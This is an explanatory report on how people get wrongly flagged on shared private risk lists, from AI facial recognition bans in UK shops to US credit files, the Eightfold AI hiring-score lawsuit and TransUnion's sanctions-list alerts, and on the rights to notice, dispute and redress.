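# Contestability and redress for people flagged on shared private AI risk lists

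## How a person ends up on a shared risk list

A shared risk list is a privately run record of people or accounts judged to be risky, which several organisations check before dealing with someone. Banks warn each other about suspected fraudsters, landlords buy reports on applicants' past evictions, shops pool photographs of people they believe have stolen, and online platforms tell each other about abusive accounts. A flag is a single warning on such a list, whether an entry, a score or an alert. The lists are much older than artificial intelligence (AI), but AI software now detects much of the suspicious behaviour, compares names and faces with the entries, and sometimes issues the refusal too.

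In a case that became public in November 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in Bromley, south-east London, escorted out Monia Indge, a former teacher with terminal cancer, and banned her from the chain nationwide. Staff had confused her with another shopper flagged by Facewatch, a company that supplies shops with facial recognition, according to Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026) and Thakur's *Why was a Sainsbury's shopper banned for life?* (2026).

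Every shared list involves three parties. The contributor adds the flag, the list operator holds the list and passes flags on, and the list user consults the list and acts on the result. One company can be both contributor and list user, since a shop that uploads its own suspects usually also wants alerts about other shops' suspects. In Bromley, Facewatch was the operator, Sainsbury's was the list user, and whoever had reported the other shopper was the contributor. Someone in Indge's position deals only with the list user, which may know very little about why the flag exists.

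### From suspicion to refusal

A flag passes through five steps before it leads to a refusal: detection, entry, sharing, matching and decision. AI can be used at any step, and each can go wrong in a different way.

Detection happens when a person or program identifies behaviour as suspicious. A shop assistant might see someone slip a bottle into their coat, a model might score a bank transfer as probable fraud, or a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) might mark a message as a threat. The typical error at this stage is a false positive, a flag on a person who did nothing. When the base rate (the share of real offenders among everyone screened) is low, false positives can outnumber correct flags even if the tool seldom errs. If 1 person in 100 is a true case, a tool must flag true cases at 99 times the rate it flags other people before half its flags are right, by the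 arithmetic in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violent crime.

Collecting more evidence about each person doesn't necessarily make flags more reliable. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that watches 1,000 indicators per person, such as places visited or payments made. An innocent person matches each one by chance half a percent of the time, and the system flags anyone who matches at least 15. The chance of matching 15 indicators named in advance is about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>, but any 15 matches trigger a flag, and an innocent person has 5 on average. The chance of reaching 15 is therefore about 0.0226%, or about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people. If the city also held 50 real offenders and the system flagged them all, fewer than one flag in five would be right.

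A system that collects more data will flag more innocent people unless someone raises the threshold. Under Pollanen's formula, a system with 2,000 indicators and the same threshold of 15 would flag roughly 83,000 innocent people. The formula treats the indicators as independent, which places and payments are not, so the exact figures matter less than how fast they rise.

At entry, the contributor turns a suspicion into a record, with a name or photograph, a reason and perhaps a severity score. An AI system can fill in all of these. A model's 80% estimate of fraud can become an unqualified "fraud" in the record. The typical error at this stage is the wrongful entry, a flag about the right person that is false, unproven, out of date or too harsh. *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, describes one from a B&M shop in Cardiff in April 2025, where staff told Byron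 Long, aged 66, that he was barred for stealing £75 of goods on an earlier visit. On that visit, Long had paid for a £7 packet of cat treats.

Some countries regulate listing directly. According to the Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *Creating a blacklist*, a business in the Netherlands may list a customer or employee only if it has a legitimate interest, such as preventing fraud, has no milder option, and can show that its interests outweigh the person's privacy.

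The operator of a shared list may keep one central database, send alerts to its members, or only answer their questions. *Keep criminals out with blacklists*, from the Dutch Chamber of Commerce (KVK), distinguishes lists internal to one company, lists for one sector and lists that cross sectors. According to the Netherlands Enterprise Agency, an internal list needs no permit in the Netherlands, but a company must apply to the data protection authority before sharing criminal data or data on unlawful or nuisance behaviour. An entry may give a code in place of the reason, which leaves the flagged person with less to argue against. The Dutch site Privacy-Web points out that a list using such codes may fall outside the category of criminal data and so avoid prior approval, though the authority reads that category more broadly than the courts do.

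AI matters less at this step than the ordinary systems that share data between firms. Flags are copied repeatedly, and the word "suspected" can drop out along the way. A list user that bans someone because of a flag may also report the ban as a new flag, which looks to the next list user like an independent suspicion from a second firm.

Matching connects a flag to the person who has just walked in or applied, using details such as names, birth dates, addresses, devices or faces. Software usually returns a degree of similarity, so somebody has to decide how close a match must be. A looser setting catches more people on the list but also wrongly matches more people who are not on it. A false match attaches one person's flag to someone else. Staff can make this mistake too. Sainsbury's staff in south London told another shopper, Warren Rajah, to leave, and SmarterArticles reports that the retailer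 said the technology had worked but staff had approached the wrong man.

A false match and a wrongful entry need different remedies, so a complaints process built for one can fail completely on the other. Rajah was falsely matched and could prove that he was someone else. He had no entry to correct, and deleting the entry that set off the alert might have cleared a real thief. Long was the person the ban was meant for, so proving his identity would not have helped. He needed somebody to review the evidence from the earlier visit.

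The list user decides how to act on a flag, and the result is often an adverse action such as a refusal, an eviction, a ban or worse terms. Some list users let software refuse people automatically above a certain score. Others have a person make the decision, which helps only if that person has the time, information and authority to disagree with the alert. In Bromley, the person between the alert and the ban made the mistake.

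### How sharing multiplies one mistake

In a hypothetical case, a bank wrongly flags a customer as a fraudster and sends the flag to a list that 20 other firms consult. The customer applies to all 20, and each independently has a 40% chance of refusing because of the flag. On average, the customer gets 8 refusals (20 × 0.4), and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 27,000 (0.6<sup>20</sup>). If the bank had not shared the flag, the customer would have lost only one account.

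Suppose the bank admits the error, and the correction reaches 14 of the 20 firms while the other 6 keep the old copy. If the customer applies to all 20 again, the average number of refusals falls by 70%, to 2.4, but the chance of at least one is still 95% (1 − 0.6<sup>6</sup>).

The calculation treats the 20 firms' choices as independent. In practice, firms that use the list may well follow a common rule, such as "refuse anyone with a fraud code". If all 20 apply the same rule, and there is a 40% chance that it covers this flag, the average is still 8 refusals, but the customer's chance of being refused by all 20 rises from about 1 in 90 million to 40%.

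Computer scientists and philosophers have debated this pattern of many decision-makers relying on the same data or model, which they call algorithmic monoculture. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) introduced the term outcome homogenization for the extent to which particular people get bad results from all of those decision-makers. In its tests on standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more homogeneous, generally more so for individuals than for groups. Results were mixed for systems built on a common pretrained model. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes the consequence as a bottleneck, where the same people meet the same error on many paths at once.

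In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think the worry about shared algorithms is overdone. Their main case is hiring. If 90 firms each hire one person from 100 candidates, 10 people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Rejection by one firm also doesn't imply rejection by the next, because the first firm has hired its top candidate and the runner-up is now first. They concede that the result changes if every firm hires anyone above a fixed score. A person is then more likely to get a job when firms judge differently, but they reply that this is only because the example has added jobs.

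For most risk lists that reply is weak. Nobody rations bank accounts or entry to a supermarket, so banning one shopper doesn't free a place for another, and the list works like the fixed pass mark. Rented flats are more like Hedden and Raghavan's jobs, since another applicant gets the home and the number of people housed may not change. Even so, their finding that a shared ranking excludes a given group no more often than separate rankings do assumes that nobody yet knows how the rankings will fall. Once a person has been falsely flagged, everybody can know that this person will come last. One of their points does support sharing: bias is easier to detect and remove in a single system than in many interacting ones. Similarly, a single list operator could be a single place to fix an error, provided that the fix then reaches every copy.

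### What a flagged person can ask for

Contestability is a person's practical ability to see, challenge and change a flag or a decision based on it. Redress is what a wrongly flagged person receives, which can be a correction with every organization that uses the list, a new decision, an apology or compensation. Laws and company policies provide for both through roughly eight rights, but few regimes grant them all.

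| Right | What it gives the flagged person | Where it falls short alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Word that a listing exists, or that a flag played a part in a refusal | The flag stays where it is |
| Access | A view of the flag and of who contributed it | Useless to someone who doesn't know which list to ask about |
| Reasons | An account of the conduct behind the flag and its weight in the decision | A vague category leaves nothing to rebut |
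| Correction | A check of a disputed flag, and its change or deletion in every copy | Does little for a false match, where the entry may be true of someone else |
| Human review | A fresh look by a person who can overturn the result | A reviewer who sees only the flag will tend to repeat it |
| Outside appeal | A ruling by a court, regulator or ombudsman independent of the three parties | Often too slow to save a flat or a job offer |
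| Compensation | Money for the loss | The person must usually show which flag caused which refusal |
| Expiry | Removal after a retention limit, the longest time a flag may stay | Comes late for the innocent, and frees the guilty on the same day |

People first need to be told about a flag, because they rarely challenge one they have never heard of. Dutch businesses must inform the people they list, who can then ask to see, correct or delete their data, according to the Netherlands Enterprise Agency. Elsewhere, people may have to find out for themselves. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates US consumer finance companies, advises job applicants who authorise a background check to ask which screening company the employer uses, so that they can check the report. Checking can also require people to hand over more personal data. Rajah, whom the system had not flagged,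 ended up sending Facewatch his passport and a headshot to prove that he was on no list, SmarterArticles reports.

### The case for sharing, and for keeping quiet

Firms share flags because a fraudster who loses an account at one bank can open another elsewhere, and a firm that knows only its own customers won't recognize repeat offenders. NL Times' *Dutch banks get green light to share information on fraudsters* explains that Dutch banks and insurers may warn each other under a strict protocol because fraudsters often hold accounts at several institutions. Going without a list can also hurt applicants, since a landlord who can't tell good tenants from bad may ask everyone for a larger deposit or fall back on prejudice.

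Contributors also worry about lawsuits, and a liability shield is meant to ease that worry by legally protecting them from being sued for sharing flags. In the United States, the Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, clarified in June 2026 what banks may share to stop scams. Pape (2026), in *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, reports that a bank lobby welcomed this and wants Congress to put the protection into law. Two bank regulators then urged banks to use the expanded shield, according to Sanneh (2026), in *OCC, FDIC encourage banks to share data on fraud*. Such a shield encourages both useful and careless warnings, and it leaves a wrongly flagged customer with fewer people to sue.

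It is harder to establish how much crime the sharing prevents. Credit Connect's *Financial firms shut hundreds of thousands of suspected money mule accounts* (2026) reports mass closures in Britain (a money mule lets criminals move stolen money through their account), while organised groups continue to move dirty money. Supporters of sharing can take this as proof that firms need to share more. Sceptics can answer that professional criminals recruit new mules, while the flags stay with people who can't change their name or face. The number of closed accounts is consistent with both views, and it doesn't show how many of the suspicions were right.

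A suspect who learns of a flag may empty the account, or work out which behaviour triggered the flag and avoid that behaviour next time. This is the argument for keeping flags secret, and it is separate from the argument for sharing them. American banks are allowed to explain why they closed an account, but they cannot reveal that they filed a suspicious activity report, a confidential report to the government. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, argues that the explanation should be compulsory within that limit.

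That position suggests a possible compromise, since telling people that they are listed, and for what sort of conduct, reveals far less than telling them which signal caught them. A short delay could protect a live investigation. The refusal already alerts a practised offender, who can test the system with a second account. Secrecy harms innocent people more, because they don't know there is anything to test. Evasion is still a real concern wherever the list of triggers is short and easy to dodge, but it is a poor reason for keeping a flag secret for years.

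### What would count as less harm

A law can grant all eight rights and change very little. Showing that a regime reduced harm requires measured evidence of fewer errors, faster correction, or better outcomes for flagged people without worse outcomes for others.

Measuring errors requires an audit that checks a random sample of flags against the underlying evidence. Disputed flags are a biased sample because they come only from people who found out and had the energy to object. Correction time should be measured from the complaint until the last list user drops the flag. In the invented case above, an operator that timed only its own deletion would report a success while six firms still held the false flag. Outcomes include flagged people's access to jobs, homes, credit and shops. They also include effects on everyone else, because list users who lose a warning may raise prices or turn away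 more people who merely resemble those they used to refuse. Each of these measures should be compared with the years before the rule or with similar people the rule didn't cover.

Fines and complaint counts can't show whether a list is doing less harm. A fine shows that a regulator found a breach and acted on it, but the flags may be just as wrong a year later. Complaints can move in the opposite direction from harm. A new duty to notify people usually increases complaints, because more people learn that they have something to complain about, and a list that nobody knows exists receives none.

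## Credit files in the United States and the right to dispute them

Credit files are among the oldest shared risk lists in the United States, and among the few whose errors anyone has measured on a broad sample of people. Three private companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, each hold a file on most American adults. Banks, card issuers and debt collectors send them records of whether people paid, and firms buy those records before they lend, hire or rent out a home. These credit bureaus are list operators, and most lenders are both contributors and list users. The typical flag is a missed payment, a default or an unpaid debt that a collector has taken over.

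Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, when credit files contained much more than debts. Senator William Proxmire, who introduced the bill, described one company with dossiers on 45 million people that covered drinking, marital trouble and adultery, largely on the word of neighbours. This history appears in Kistler and Bhaumik (2026), *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, which opened a lawsuit under the same Act over AI hiring software. The Senate report on the bill argued for notice on the grounds that people who don't know they lost a job or a loan because of a report have no chance to tell their side.

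### Which lists the Act covers

The Act applies to "consumer reports", which must meet three conditions. The report must come from a consumer reporting agency, meaning a firm that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. It must bear on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or "mode of living", a list that covers almost anything. And someone must use the information, or expect to use it, to decide whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or a few other things, such as a tenancy.

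The eligibility requirement in the Fair Credit Reporting Act's definition of a consumer report excludes many risk lists. Inside Class Actions (2022) describes a suit against The Retail Equation, which scores shoppers to help retailers spot suspicious returns. The court held that the score was not a consumer report because it had no bearing on anyone's eligibility for credit, even though the company called itself a "consumer reporting agency". By the same reasoning, a list used only to decide who may enter a shop would probably fall outside the Act.

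The Act also excludes a firm's report of its own dealings with a person. A bank that tells another bank "this customer defaulted on our loan" is not issuing a consumer report, but a bureau that collects such statements from many banks and sells them is. Similar reasoning helped LinkedIn in 2015. LinkedIn sold employers a "reference search" that found people who had once worked alongside an applicant. Mintz (2015) reports that a magistrate judge ruled the results were not consumer reports, partly because LinkedIn's users had given it the information in order to share it.

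### From notice to expiry

A bureau may release a report only for a purpose on the Act's list, such as a credit application, an insurance policy, a job or a tenancy, and it must take reasonable steps to check who is asking and why. Before ordering a report, an employer must also tell the applicant in a separate document, get written permission, and certify to the reporting agency that it is following these rules.

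If a lender refuses someone because of a credit report, it must send an adverse action notice. The notice names the bureau, explains that the bureau did not make the decision, and tells the person about their right to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. A lender sends this notice after the refusal, but an employer must send applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them, so that they have time to object. The employer rule is far more useful to someone with a wrongful entry, because a correction made after someone else has been hired does not get the applicant the job.

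People can also check their files without waiting for a refusal. Amendments in 2003 required each of the three bureaus to provide a free report once a year, and the bureaus now permanently offer free weekly reports. The file must include the sources of the information.

Most negative items expire after seven years. Bankruptcies can stay for ten, and criminal convictions have no federal limit. The limits don't apply to reports for large loans or better-paid jobs.

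A bureau's central duty on accuracy is to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". A bureau that took reasonable care can therefore report something false without breaking the law. Sometimes the bureau itself causes the error. For about three weeks in 2022, Equifax sent lenders wrong credit scores because of a coding mistake. Equifax said the score moved by 25 points or more for fewer than 300,000 people. It later agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*. No bank had reported anything false, and the affected consumers had no wrong entry in their files to dispute.

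### One dispute, step by step

In *Panchenko v. Comenity Capital Bank*, an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Oleksandr Panchenko alleges that an identity thief opened credit cards in his name and ran up debts. Comenity, one of the card issuers, reported the debt on its card to all three bureaus. Panchenko discovered the damage to his credit score when he moved to the United States from Ukraine in April 2023. He disputed the debt repeatedly without success, then sued. By his account, this is a false match because the debt belongs to the thief.

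Someone disputing an entry in their credit file first complains to the bureau online, by phone or by post, and can include evidence such as a police report. Each of the three major bureaus keeps its own file, so a debt that appears in all three may need three complaints.

The bureau then has five business days to pass the dispute to the contributor. It uses e-OSCAR, an online system that the large bureaus share. Staff or software reduce the complaint to a standard code, such as the one for "not his/hers", and may add a line or so of text. A letter explaining a stolen passport, a foreign address and a date of arrival can reach the bank as the same code used for thousands of other disputes. When the CFPB reviewed e-OSCAR in 2012, the bureaus generally did not forward the documents people sent in. The system began allowing attachments the following year.

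The contributor then investigates and replies that the entry is right, wrong or in need of a change. The bureau has 30 days from the complaint to finish, or 45 if the person sends more information during that time. If the contributor doesn't answer in time, or can't verify the entry, the bureau must delete or correct it. This default rule is one of the Act's best features for flagged people, because a contributor can't keep a disputed entry unchanged by ignoring the complaint.

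The bureau sends the person the result within five business days of finishing its investigation. If the contributor has confirmed the entry, it stays. The person can add a short statement to the file, ask how the bureau checked the entry, complain to a regulator or go to court.

Linda Johnson's case shows how an investigation can confirm a mistake. MBNA, a card issuer, reported that Johnson owed a balance on a credit card account. She said the account was her husband's and that she had only been an authorised user. When her disputes arrived, MBNA's staff compared the name and address on the form with the company's computer records, which listed her as responsible for the debt. They did not look for the original application, which would have shown whose account it was. In *Johnson v. MBNA* (2004), a federal appeals court upheld a jury verdict for her and held that a contributor must carry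 out a reasonable investigation, not a cursory one.

MBNA's staff were checking the flag against the record that had produced it, and the two will agree whether or not the record is true. The problem is worse with identity theft, because the thief has applied with the victim's real name and Social Security number, so a check that compares only identifying details will find a match.

Incentives have the same effect. Lenders pay the bureaus, and the people in the files can't take their files elsewhere. A lender that admits an error may have to give up a debt. The bureaus reply that many disputes are not made in good faith. "Credit repair" firms charge customers to dispute accurate entries in bulk, hoping that some contributor will miss the deadline. The Act allows bureaus to dismiss frivolous disputes. Such abuse is a drawback of the default rule, but it doesn't explain why staff would decline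 to open the original application in a dispute like Johnson's.

A successful dispute has limits too. A contributor that finds an error must send the correction to the other nationwide bureaus, which partly solves the copying problem. But a bureau notifies firms that already bought the report only if the person asks. Even then, it notifies only those that received the report in the past six months, or two years for employers. A lender that refused a loan doesn't have to reconsider the application.

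### Who can be sued, and for what

The Act relies heavily on private lawsuits, and it treats bureaus and contributors very differently.

| What went wrong | Who can act | What they can get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bureau breaks the Act wilfully | The flagged person | Actual losses, or $100 to $1,000 without proof of loss, plus possible punitive damages and legal fees |
| A bureau breaks the Act through negligence | The flagged person | Actual losses and legal fees |
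| A contributor sends false information | Federal and state authorities only | Penalties and orders |
| A contributor fails to investigate a dispute that a bureau passed on | The flagged person | The same sums as against a bureau |
| A false flag damages someone's reputation | The flagged person, who must usually prove malice or intent to injure | Damages under state law |

Someone who finds a false debt on their credit file will naturally contact the bank that reported it. The bank may have legal duties when it hears from them, but the customer can't sue under the Fair Credit Reporting Act if it ignores those duties. Only a dispute made through the credit bureau creates a duty for the bank that the customer can enforce in court.

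The last row is the liability shield, which Congress granted in exchange for the Act's duties. It protects bureaus, contributors and list users from most claims of defamation, invasion of privacy and negligence over the information they report. Someone it covers can carelessly repeat a false statement without being liable for defamation.

Negligence claims are hard to bring because the person must prove the harm the error caused, and lenders seldom put in writing that a single entry determined their decision. The $100 minimum for wilful breaches doesn't require that proof, so much of the litigation is about what "wilful" means. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that reckless disregard of the Act is enough, but that a firm is not reckless if it followed a mistaken but reasonable reading of the law. New kinds of list operator benefit from that rule because the law on them is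 least settled.

Since *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), people also need a concrete injury to sue for damages in federal court. State courts may allow suits without one. *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, 2026) describes a California ruling that people can sue under the Act in state court without such an injury, though the state's appeal courts disagree on this.

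### How many files are wrong

In 2003 Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, to study the accuracy of credit reports. The main results came out in 2013. Researchers recruited 1,001 people whose credit scores roughly matched the national distribution, and trained staff reviewed each person's reports from all three bureaus with them. Participants who found a possible error that could matter to a lender disputed it in the normal way, and the researchers then had the reports scored again.

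Of the 1,001 participants, 262 found at least one potentially material error. The bureaus changed at least one report for 206 of them, and the credit score changed for 129. Fifty-two people, about 5% of all participants, moved into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper car loan. If the same share held for the roughly 200 million people with credit files, about 10 million would be paying too much or being wrongly refused.

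The industry's trade association found the same figures reassuring because only about 2% of reports contained an error that changed the person's risk category. Both rates are correct, but the rate per person describes the risk better, because a person has three reports and usually can't choose which one a lender buys.

The 5% figure also depends on the dispute process. The researchers counted an error as confirmed only when a bureau changed the report, so they didn't count false entries that a contributor wrongly verified. In a 2015 follow-up, the FTC went back to 121 participants who had at least one unresolved dispute. Of these, 37 now accepted that the disputed information was right, while 84 still believed that some of it was wrong. Half of those 84 planned to give up. Some of the 84 may be mistaken, as the 37 were, but the true rate of harmful errors is probably somewhat above 5%. The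 follow-up also found that deleted negative information had reappeared for only two people, about 1% of those whose reports the bureaus had changed.

Participants in the FTC's study had a coach, free reports and a reason to finish, whereas most people read their reports alone, if at all. *A Broken System*, a 2021 Consumer Reports survey, collected answers from almost 6,000 volunteers, 34% of whom found at least one error. That figure is weak evidence of whether accuracy has improved since 2013, because many of the errors concerned personal details such as an old address, and people who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer. Measuring any improvement would require repeating the FTC's study.

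### The 2015 settlement and the records that disappeared

In March 2015 the three bureaus settled with New York's attorney general, and in May they settled with 31 other states and paid $6 million. They promised that trained staff would look at the documents in certain disputes, including those over identity theft and files that mix two people's records. They also agreed to wait 180 days before adding medical debts, to give insurers time to pay, and to drop debts that didn't arise from a contract, such as parking fines.

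The largest change came from stricter identity requirements for public records. Bureaus had been collecting civil judgments and tax liens (claims by the government on a taxpayer's property) from court records, many of which lacked a Social Security number or date of birth. Matching on little more than a name and address can easily put one person's debts on the file of someone with the same name. From July 2017 the bureaus accepted a public record only if it included a name, an address and either a Social Security number or date of birth, and only if someone had checked the courthouse for updates within 90 days. Almost no civil judgments qualified, so the bureaus removed them, along with about half of the tax liens. They removed the remaining liens by April 2018.

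FICO, the company behind the most widely used credit score, estimated before the deletion that about 12 million people would see their scores rise. Roughly 11 million of them would gain under 20 points, and about 700,000 would gain 40 or more. The gains were small because most people with a court judgment also had other bad entries, which stayed. Economists have studied deletions like this one to find out whether lenders lose useful information.

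The cleanup did not depend on disputes, so it helped people who had never seen their files, including those who would have lost a dispute because the entry matched a court clerk's record. It also removed correct judgments along with false ones. It resulted from state prosecutors negotiating with the bureaus over how they admit records, after the federal right to dispute had left these entries in place for decades.

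### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 the CFPB received about 3.2 million complaints, more than four in five of them about credit or consumer reporting. Credit repair firms account for an unknown share of these complaints, so the total is a poor measure of how many files are wrong. Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High* cites a study by the legal analytics firm Lex Machina, which found that federal consumer protection suits reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of credit reporting disputes.

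The CFPB sued Experian on January 7, 2025, over the same weakness in the dispute process that Johnson had encountered. According to the CFPB's running case summary, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, Experian routinely just forwarded disputes to the contributor and adopted its answer, even when it had evidence that the contributor was unreliable. Fortune reports that the agency accuses Experian of accepting some replies that were "improbable or illogical on their face". The CFPB also alleges that Experian sent people confusing notices about the outcome.

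A second allegation is that Experian let deleted debts return to people's files. Lenders often sell unpaid debts to collectors, so a collector may report a debt after the person has had the lender's entry deleted. The CFPB says Experian's matching failed to recognise such debts when the new report came from a new contributor, so a person could win a dispute and find the same debt back in the file under another company's name. Only two people in the FTC's follow-up saw information return, which suggests this was rare among its participants, but a small sample in one period can't rule out a fault that appears mainly when debts change hands.

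Experian denies wrongdoing and has mostly argued that the claims were brought too late. The court first found some of them too old. The CFPB then pointed to an agreement that had paused the time limit, and in October 2025 the judge let the case go on, despite Experian's objection that a different Experian company had signed the agreement. An earlier ruling, described in Bloomberg Law's *Experian Must Face Biden-Era Suit Over Consumer Data Disputes* (2025), had allowed the claim that Experian sent contributors incomplete records of disputes. In 2026 the two sides were exchanging evidence, and no court had yet decided whether the allegations were true. In *Experian Accused of Improperly Investigating Disputes, Threatening Consumers’ Access to Credit*, published by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, the center's lawyer Chi Chi Wu calls the investigations by Experian and others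 perfunctory and says this has gone on for decades.

The Experian case is an exception to the CFPB's recent direction. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) counts six other enforcement actions involving the Act that the agency dropped. In May 2025 the agency also withdrew 67 guidance documents, several of them on credit reporting. These included guidance against matching people by name alone and an explanation of what counts as a reasonable investigation. The Act itself did not change, so people can still sue on the same grounds, but they no longer have those official interpretations to support their case.

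The agency also reversed its view of state law. In 2022 it argued that the Act overrides only a narrow set of state rules, which left states room to ban medical debts from credit reports, for example. In October 2025 it issued an interpretation that the Act overrides state laws across broad areas of credit reporting. Courts don't have to follow either reading, but the new one gives bureaus an argument against the states just as federal enforcement shrinks. A group of states had obtained the 2015 settlement.

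### Are AI profiles of job applicants consumer reports?

On January 20, 2026, two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, a California company that makes hiring software. Large employers such as Microsoft and PayPal use the software. Kistler, who has worked in product and project management for about 19 years, applied for two jobs at PayPal in December 2025 through a web address that included Eightfold's name, and got no interview. The National Law Review quotes her as saying, "I deserve to know what's being collected about me".

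The software produces a "match score". Kistler and Bhaumik describe the process using Eightfold's own engineering posts. A language model first compares the applicant's history with the job description. The system then calculates features such as overlap in skills, likely future job titles, and similarity to the hiring manager and to people who did well in the role. A final model, trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes, combines these features into a score from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. Employers see a ranked list, and according to the complaint they often discard low-ranked applicants before anyone reads their applications. A low score would then work as a flag, even though no contributor reported anything bad about the applicant.

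The plaintiffs say Eightfold's score is a consumer report because the company assembles and evaluates information on people and passes the result to other firms, knowing they will use it for hiring. They argue that Eightfold should therefore have made employers certify that they had told applicants about the report, obtained their permission, and given them a copy and a chance to object before any rejection. The plaintiffs don't have to prove that the score is biased or even inaccurate, only that Eightfold skipped these steps. By contrast, the lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* accuses another hiring-software company of discrimination.

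Eightfold answers that it sells software and is not a reporting agency. In April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the Act doesn't cover software that analyses what applicants provide for an employer's internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In its July reply it said that it doesn't compile dossiers from outside sources or sell reports, and called the Act a lasting solution "just to a different problem" (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). Fisher Phillips reports that Eightfold has told the press it does "not scrape social media and the like".

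*The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (Polenberg, 2026) gives the fullest public defence of this position. Polenberg, a trial lawyer who represents businesses, argues that the person who operates a tool is responsible for it, not the company that built it. Polenberg wants the court to ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to whom, and who controlled the system, and thinks new rules for AI should come from legislatures.

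Polenberg's point that AI tools produce an output only when a user activates them is weak, because a credit bureau also produces a report only when a lender asks for one, and the Act still covers bureaus. The questions about data and control are much better, but the answers depend on facts that the two sides dispute. If Eightfold only ranks the résumés that PayPal received, using PayPal's criteria, it looks more like spreadsheet software. If it adds information from elsewhere, or keeps what someone told one employer and uses it when they apply to another, it looks more like a bureau.

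The complaint supports the second picture with some evidence from Eightfold's privacy policy, which names LinkedIn, Stack Overflow and GitHub as sources for candidate profiles and describes inferences about a person's attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes. The claim that Eightfold collected Kistler's own social media, location and browsing data is weaker, because she makes it "upon information and belief", the legal phrase for something a plaintiff suspects but can't yet show. She could hardly offer stronger evidence without seeing her file, and she is suing over access to it.

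A harder question is whether training data counts. Eightfold advertises a model that learned from more than 1.5 billion data points. Even if the software uses only Kistler's résumé to assess her, her score depends on data about other people's careers. In an October 2024 circular, summarised in Cooley's *CFPB Says FCRA May Govern Background Report Providers and Users* (2024), the CFPB said that the Act often covers scores that employers buy from third parties. The complaint relies on a passage suggesting that a firm could "assemble" or "evaluate" consumer information by collecting data to train such an algorithm. The agency withdrew the circular in May 2025, eight months before the suit, but the circular's reasoning may still persuade a judge.

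The withdrawal may matter even more for damages. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), which treats the main question as open, notes that fixed damages and long-standing precedent make the Act attractive to plaintiffs. For a class of 100,000 applicants, damages of $100 to $1,000 each would total $10 million to $100 million. California's parallel law lets someone who sues alone claim at least $10,000, but that minimum doesn't apply in class actions. Under the *Safeco* rule, however, Eightfold could lose on the definition and still avoid the fixed federal damages for its past conduct if the judge finds its reading of the Act was reasonable.

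The plaintiffs filed the case in a California state court. It then moved to federal court, where it was still at the pleading stage in late April, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Epstein Becker Green (2026), in a late-summer survey of AI employment law, still treated the question as open. The move may become an issue, because a federal judge who found no concrete injury would normally send the case back to state court.

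If the plaintiffs win, applicants would learn that a score exists and receive a copy before a rejection. The Act's general right to see one's file does not cover "risk scores or predictors", so the employer's copy might be the only way to see the score. An applicant could dispute a wrong job title or a missing degree, and the corrected profile might score higher. The score itself, such as 2 out of 5, would be harder to correct because it is a prediction, and neither Eightfold nor the employer has a record that would show whether it was right about someone who was never hired.

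## False terrorist-list alerts at TransUnion

In September 2002, TransUnion began selling lenders alerts that an applicant might be a terrorist or drug trafficker. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of people with whom American firms may not do business, and a firm that lends to someone on it risks a large fine. The product, OFAC Advisor, compared the applicant's name with the names on the list and printed an alert on the credit report if it found a similar one.

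The Treasury's sanctions list is official and public, but the errors arose in TransUnion's private matching. TransUnion sent a vendor, Accuity, only a person's name to compare against the list, even when it also had their birth date, address and Social Security number. Before adding a tax lien or bankruptcy to a file, TransUnion required at least one of those details to match in addition to the name. It dropped that rule for the sanctions list because a name was the only detail that every entry had. Its legal department had concluded that the Fair Credit Reporting Act did not cover the alerts, so the company skipped its usual accuracy checks and left the alerts out of the reports it showed to consumers.

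### The Cortez judgment

Chief Judge McKee (2010), in *Cortez v. Trans Union, LLC*, describes how Sandra Cortez, then 60, went to buy a car in Colorado in March 2005. She had first downloaded her own TransUnion report, which showed a score of about 760 and no alert. The copy TransUnion sold to the dealer carried eight alerts about a Sandra Cortes Quintero, a woman 27 years younger. Staff asked Cortez whether she had ever lived abroad and told her they would have to check with the FBI. By her account, she spent six and a half hours at the dealership.

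Cortez then contacted TransUnion four times. Its staff told her that her report had no alerts, which was true only of the version consumers could see. The alerts were still there when the dealer printed a new report in June, and when a landlord checked her report a year later. TransUnion's policy was never to investigate disputes about these alerts. A jury awarded her $50,000 for the harm and $750,000 in punitive damages, but the trial judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000.

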